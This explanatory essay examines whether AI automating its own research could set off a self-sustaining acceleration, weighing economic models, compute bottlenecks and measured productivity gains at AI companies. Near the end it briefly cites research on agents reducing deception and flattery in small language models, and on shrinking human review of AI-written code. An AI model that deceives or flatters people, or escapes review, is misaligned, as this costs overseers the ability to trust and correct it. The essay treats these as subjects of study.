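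To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between those two models, Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have taken a gain of about twelvefold.

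By this calculation the strength of the loop is about 0.56, which is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only people's productivity, and research effort depends on chips too, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. If the true gain were twofold, the strength would be 0.28. Both values are below the threshold, as are the 0.4 implied by METR's study of Anthropic and the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's estimate.

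But the current strength could be higher, because the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the gain from each point rose steadily from zero over that period, an average of 9% would imply about 17% for the latest point, which is above the threshold. If the total gain were twofold instead, the latest point would be worth about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

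The result is just as sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress. The calibration assumes a tripling each year, but the paper also cites Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold a year. If research input still triples, r rises to about 2.1 and the required gain falls from 15% per point to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note on METR's website. They describe it as a first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

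### Growth spurts and narrow capabilities

A loop can pass the threshold and later drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than others, which would cause temporary growth spurts.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. Each round of research halves the cost of that process:

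| Round | First process | Second process | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% |

The second process improves as much in the fourth round as in the first, but it now accounts for so little of the cost that the improvement barely raises overall efficiency. Overall efficiency can at most double unless AI also learns to improve the first process. Physical limits have a similar effect. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed.

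AI probably helps most where a result takes few resources to check, such as making an existing model run faster. Testing a new model architecture takes more. METR found a similar pattern when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found easy improvements at first but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour continued to produce gains. The experiment covers only one optimisation task, so it is only modest evidence about AI research as a whole.

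The acceleration METR found at Anthropic could be such a growth spurt. We can't tell from its size, but the kinds of improvement AI makes would help us tell. If AI went on to improve architectures and other things that are expensive to test, the bottleneck in the example above would be disappearing.

Algorithmic progress could also accelerate without making AI much more useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Of the two, only narrow capabilities affect whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates in their model. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them fast enough. That might not happen if, for instance, broad capabilities depend on data that companies find hard to collect.

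Skill at improving algorithms overlaps with programming and mathematics, where results are also easy to check. An acceleration could therefore bring remarkable results in those fields but slow progress in jobs with vague goals or delayed feedback. It could spread to those jobs if the narrow systems produced, for example, a way to build models that learn from far fewer examples. Until then, gradualists could be right about the economy even if progress in algorithms was accelerating.

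Broad capabilities matter for a loop that is slower than the research loop, in which revenue from useful AI pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this slower loop in their theory but not in their calibration. Because it strengthens the feedback, the total could pass the threshold before the research loop does on its own.

### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

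Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects to the way the Jones equation adds up research input. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. That seems wrong, because some tasks are beyond weak researchers no matter how many there are.

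Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency.

The tasks in his model are complements, so a shortage of work on one limits the value of work on the others. He sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.61. If AI could do half of a company's research tasks, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. But if the company had 1,000 human researchers and only enough chips to run AI labour equivalent to 3,000 more, its total research labour would quadruple, so output could rise at most fourfold.

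Automated research keeps speeding itself up only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains don't help much if people still do too many of the tasks, and neither do capability gains if the same chips have to be divided among more tasks. The slower kind of progress therefore eventually limits the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind, and both must be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

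#### The two returns

The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. With staff at leading AI companies as the input, the return is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

Estimating the return on capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. He uses the tasks that METR timed people on to estimate how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

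He then counts only the 46% of growth in time horizons that he attributes to software, because the model holds computing power constant. At that rate, the share of work that only people can do shrinks by about 69% a year. After adjusting for growth in research input and for how well tasks can replace each other, he estimates a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

This estimate uses only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. With all tasks longer than one hour included, Tadepalli's calculation gives a return of about 1.4. The estimate also assumes that time horizons on METR's tasks grow as quickly as those on real research. AI could be much worse at real research without changing the result, since only the growth rate matters. But if the flat results Naam found in OpenAI's record of research tasks persisted, the return on capability would be close to zero.

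#### What the simulations show

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| Which returns are above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so acceleration is self-sustaining | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and his data describe past rather than current AI development. But the figure shows that the available evidence, when put through this model, hardly favours either side.

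The simulations are more useful for identifying the main source of uncertainty, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them. Knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

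Tadepalli averages four widely differing estimates of that rate. In natural logs, they are 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year. The first gets half of the total weight because it measures the cost of running AI rather than training it. The lowest covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing. Leaving it out would raise the return on efficiency from 1.07 to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower the return to 0.1. Where the central estimate falls relative to the threshold therefore depends largely on how much weight this unusually low estimate should get.

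The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and this need could prevent an acceleration even if both returns were above 1. The model could also underestimate acceleration, because it treats AI with much better research taste than any person only as more efficient, when such AI might make possible research that no number of ordinary researchers could do. Finally, it assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it does not describe full automation.

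### Present strength and long-run strength

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, while Tadepalli's central estimates put both of his returns above the threshold. The two results are compatible because the first estimates how strong the loop has been since early 2025, with people still doing much of the research, while the second estimates how strong it would become after AI had taken over nearly all of that work.

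His equations show how much these can differ. In the simplest case, AI can do enough different tasks that the amount of AI labour is the only constraint. Total research labour is then human labour plus AI labour, and the strength of the loop is the return on efficiency multiplied by AI's share of the total. The table compares his central estimate of 1.07 with the 0.8 that results from counting chips for experiments as a research input.

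| AI's share of research labour | Research uplift | Strength if the return is 1.07 | Strength if the return is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.02 | 0.76 |

If the return is 1.07, the loop reaches the threshold only once AI provides about 93% of research labour, and if the return is 0.8, it never does. But when AI provides a quarter of the labour, the loop's strength differs by only 0.07 between the two cases, and the estimates for 2025 and 2026 are much less precise than that.

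The loop can weaken over time. If AI labour is plentiful but can do only a few tasks, each newly automated task relieves a serious bottleneck. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour and 30% of tasks automated, Tadepalli's equations give a strength of about 2.9, which later falls towards 1.07. The estimates of 0.1 to 0.6 for the actual loop suggest that AI research does not currently combine plentiful AI labour with few automated tasks. They are also evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration having already begun, and against models that predicted one by now.

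They are not evidence against a model in which the loop strengthens as AI takes over more of the research. In Davidson's model, for example, an r of 1.25 keeps the loop below the threshold until AI does 80% of the work. Suppose someone with this view had given a 90% chance that the loop would still be below the threshold in 2026, and a gradualist had given 100%. The Bayes factor in favour of gradualism is then 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. It would be much larger if AI came to do most of the research and the loop stopped getting stronger.

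## Can AI research speed up if computing power does not?

Better software lets an AI company run more automated researchers, but it doesn't add chips. This is the main reason gradualists doubt that automated research will keep accelerating. Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method will work without testing it, and tests take computing power. If a company's chips are already busy with experiments, a thousand more researchers may only make the wait for chips longer. The condition that the returns to research, r, must be above 1 doesn't account for this wait, because it treats researchers as the only research input.

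### Substitutes and complements

How much extra researchers help depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, written σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ%. The two inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. They could be substitutes, for instance, because researchers who are short of chips can plan their experiments more carefully.

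Economists usually assume that σ is constant and calculate research input, F, as:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays the same. Labour and computing power both start at 1 and have equal weight. If σ is 2, research input rises from 1 to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, it rises only to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. The table gives the increase for these and other values.

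| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. With σ at 0.83, enough AI labour would still speed up research about thirtyfold before growing difficulty slowed it again. The argument for gradual progress therefore requires σ to be well below 1. Research input would then grow only as fast as computing power once AI labour is plentiful. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so research would continue at roughly its present pace.

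*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips in each case. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, new ideas must become easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

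The middle case supports the acceleration model less than it appears to. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which leaves labour with a weight of one third. Acceleration would then require r to be above 3, but their central estimate for language models is 1.89, and their other estimates are lower.

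### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, from 2014 to 2024, each cover one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of computing is the rental price of the chips each company probably used.

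The baseline version of their model relates computing power per employee to the price of labour relative to computing. It gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like strong substitutes. The alternative version replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the inputs would be perfect complements.

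The answers conflict because the two versions measure the price of research differently. One version uses the price of computing, which fell sharply relative to the price of researchers' time. Companies responded by increasing computing power per employee more than proportionally, which suggests that computing and researchers can substitute for each other. The other version uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Yet companies kept shifting their spending towards computing, which suggests that extra staff could not replace the experiments.

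Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong because they had no yearly figures for research computing. They relied instead on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, even though they wanted to measure its effect.

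Whitfill and Wu's baseline result is less stable than they suggest. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculate the price of computing differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. A general rise in researchers' productivity could also have raised both their pay and their use of chips, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these findings inconclusive. That verdict is fair, and both estimates are weak evidence.

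### How much past progress depended on scale

AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 23% of the spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

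These figures show that companies think experiments are worth spending heavily on. They don't show what better researchers could achieve with fewer experiments, because a company's budget reflects the researchers it has now. The figures also measure spending rather than calculations performed, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that algorithmic progress itself depends on scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding estimates from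 other studies still left the total at small scale below a hundredfold.

Much of the missing progress appears only in larger models. The main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage is 352-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the computing power that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. The largest training runs that year used far more.

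The other example is how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. A rule published in 2020 put too much into model size, and the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 corrected this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, the correction and the transformer together account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct. That total, 3,360-fold, is well short of 22,000 and depends on extrapolating from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

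A fixed stock of chips would not necessarily have prevented 88% of algorithmic progress. If someone invented an equally good successor to the transformer today, companies could use it at today's scale and get most of the benefit at once. A fixed stock would rule out further gains from growth in scale. At the computing power of 2017, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold, so larger training runs alone increased it more than fourfold by 2023. Attributing this increase to research will lead to an overestimate of r for a world with fixed computing power.

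Scale also affects which ideas researchers discover, because an idea that greatly improves a large model may do little for a small one, or even make it worse. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might make many such mistakes. However, Gundlach and colleagues themselves detected the transformer's growing advantage with very small models, by training several sizes and comparing the trends. Knowing which design to examine made their task much easier, but their method shows that small experiments can sometimes reveal what will happen at large scale.

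### Forethought's replies

Davidson answers the gradualist argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), beginning with the economic estimates that sceptics use. Epoch AI had cited a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. Davidson objects that such estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

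His most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so both inputs to research grow without any new chips. This reply fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because a more efficient algorithm reduces the computing power needed for the experiment and for the largest training run in the same proportion. With all computing power fixed, a company can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments.

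Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments matter so much. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is good evidence against a σ of zero for these experiments, and it also contradicts the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured progress came from applying older inventions in ever larger training runs, which would have hidden some of the harm from having fewer experiments.

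Davidson also expects AI to choose experiments better, end unsuccessful ones early and learn more from small ones. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, need few experiments. Companies could concentrate on the approach least limited by chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers considered a 900-fold increase in research labour. They thought computing power would probably become a bottleneck, but also that AI could get much more out of the same experiments. Their view fits a σ somewhat below 1. At 0.83, for example, 900 times as much labour would speed up research about tenfold.

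Davidson guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, partly because he thinks a ceiling below ten times the present speed is implausible. That judgement is an intuition about what very capable researchers could do, not a measurement. He also argues that differences within his range matter little until AI has multiplied research labour by more than a thousand. But the formula above already gives a considerable difference for a thousandfold increase, which would speed up research 10-fold at the lower end of the range and 32-fold at the upper end.

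He is one of the main defenders of the idea of a software-driven explosion, but overall he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without additional hardware. A smaller acceleration would be more likely.

### Why history cannot settle it

Past progress provides little evidence about σ because labour and computing power grew together. If both triple, the formula gives three times as much research input whether σ is 2, 1 or 0. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been roughly tripling each year.

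Different values of σ imply slightly different past growth in research input, but the differences are too small to help much in telling which value is right. On the figures that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, or 49-fold and 13-fold over three years. With equal weights on the two, research input would have grown 28-fold if σ is 2 and 20-fold if σ is 0.5. These growth rates differ by about 11% a year, while the estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold.

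Smooth progress doesn't show whether a lack of computing power will limit automated research. Progress would differ between the two cases only if research labour grew much faster than computing power, as it would if AI took over research.

AI companies may have begun to shift computing power from experiments to AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that run coding models are not available for experiments. But OpenAI did not say how large the share had become, so outsiders can't tell how much labour it added or how many experiments it gave up.

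### Varying labour and chips separately

Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment to separate the effects of the two inputs by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better data. If better data explain most of that progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven explosion less likely.

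Cunningham and colleagues would ideally randomise how much labour, as well as computing power, each team gets. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

The survey would probably tell us little about σ, even if managers answered accurately. Doubling labour raises research input by a factor of 1.46 if σ is 2 and 1.33 if σ is 0.5, and few managers would have the experience to tell the two apart. A tenfold increase in labour raises it by a factor of 4.3 if σ is 2 and 1.8 if σ is 0.5. AI labour makes a test of that size much more practical, since a company can run ten times as many agents without hiring anyone.

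Nobody appears to have published such a test by early October 2026. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues still listed one as "ideal new data" in September 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, from the same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also called the evidence on computing power mixed. They think the main uncertainty is whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

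*TasteVal* (2026) addresses part of the question by comparing AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. An AI researcher gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip and decides what to test, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments. Because computing power is fixed, the comparison can test one of Davidson's main claims, that better choices make up for a lack of chips. But it can't show how the value of those choices changes with a larger computing budget.

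*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) has more variation in computing power, but the agents themselves decided how much to use. Runs by the same agent on the same model tended to score higher when they used more of their computing budget, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. An agent whose search is going well may continue for longer, so the correlation doesn't show that a larger budget would have helped. In the 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget, the agents chose methods that needed less computation and still completed all 40 experiments they were allowed.

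The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, fixes the hardware at eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), the contest had credited AI agents with four recent contributions by April 2026. In a July study of the same task, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR also counted what agents spend on AI models and experiments, so the study can show the budget at which people become cheaper than agents. To measure σ, METR would have to vary the amount of labour and the number of chips independently. Even then, the result would apply to a small model, and the transformer's history is a reason to doubt that it would hold for the largest training runs.

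## What does AI's measured help with AI research show?

Under the acceleration model, AI will speed up its own development, so measurements of how much AI already helps researchers should be the most direct evidence about the model. These measurements differ greatly, even within one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll, its research staff estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Yet in August, Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

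All three figures come from Anthropic, and they could all be right. More code may not mean more useful tasks completed, completed tasks may not produce research results, and a shortage of chips may delay good results. Only faster progress in AI itself can sustain a feedback loop, and this is the hardest of these effects to measure.

### More code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. That share shows very little about how much more work gets done. If Claude wrote every line but engineers spent as long checking the code as they once spent writing it, they would get no more work done than before.

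Code per engineer is closer to what matters, but AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a study that followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer within a year. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

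That comparison includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change in other developers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output. Two other methods, which compare new users only with developers who had not yet started, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But productive developers may also use AI more because they have more to do, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

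The additional code also overloaded the people who had to check it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, so quality probably did not collapse, but He and colleagues did not measure what the added code achieved. In older repositories, where developers work around years of existing code, the gain was only 12% and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

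People are also reviewing a smaller share of the code in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI code from 224 organisations, where at least 17% of recent pull requests show traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, but fewer than 30% of those from "fleet operators", down from about 50% in early 2024. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

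Epoch AI tried to measure the work in the code instead of counting lines. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. AI clearly increased output on those days, but an engineer without AI would probably have skipped some of those changes and done something more important, so the hours saved overstate the value gained.

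### Faster tasks

A randomised trial can measure how much time AI saves on tasks that people want to do. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

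In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers returning from the first trial and 4% less among the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks these results are probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and three that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

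Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Because of these problems, METR is redesigning the study and regards its results as only weak evidence about how much AI's help has grown since the first trial, which is now out of date.

Surveys don't require people who are willing to work without AI, but they rely on respondents' judgement. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI greatly speeds up some unimportant work. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly benefit the project.

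Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

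Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5-fold a year later. They therefore expected uplift to keep growing, but more slowly. This fits the gradualist view, but the forecast is weak evidence because respondents find it hard to judge even AI's present effect. The same difficulty affects Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

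### Research by AI agents

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. This figure measures how much the agents are used, not what they achieve, since time spent on bad ideas also counts.

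OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures because other parts of research will become bottlenecks.

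Anthropic published a different measure in September 2026, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The sudden rise may partly reflect the cut-off between helping and leading, because many tasks can cross it at about the same time even if AI improves steadily.

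Agents do best when a computer can score each attempt. Before every release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up was about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warns that the figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't represent speed-ups of its real training runs.

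*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied this kind of search to AI safety. Its agents looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. Experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. In all seven cases, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this.

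The comparison gives the agents two advantages. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, random error alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this second advantage, and they don't treat the comparison as a direct contest because of the first. However, the top methods also reduced all ten faults on tests that the agents had never seen, so the improvement over the original models is probably real, even if the lead over people is uncertain.

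In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that no program can score. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 for running the model and an additional budget for chips. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

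The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected errors the agents could not resolve. The agents' research judgement was much worse. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

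Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. The results suggest that, in mid-2026, agents could do most of the work in a research project but could not run one well.

The implications for acceleration depend on how much progress needs open-ended research. Anthropic argues that major ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from trying things, finding what breaks and fixing it. A reconstruction of language-model history by Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the efficiency gains they could explain. If such ideas remain as important, the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found would limit progress more than the successes of scored search would speed it up.

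However, AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the work had turned out, judged that Opus 4.5 improved on the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. When the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

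Poor judgement may also be harder to notice than poor engineering. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on questions whose answers are hard to check could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents detect. A company that relied on such research could believe it was making faster progress than it was.

### From code to the pace of research

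Kwa estimates how much an eightfold increase in code should speed up research. He starts with a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, and assumes that AI helps with nothing else:

research uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers whose coding speeds up will move their time to other work. Eight times as much code then implies a very large speed-up per hour of coding, which frees a lot of time. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce that much code. The share of time spent coding affects uplift much more. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

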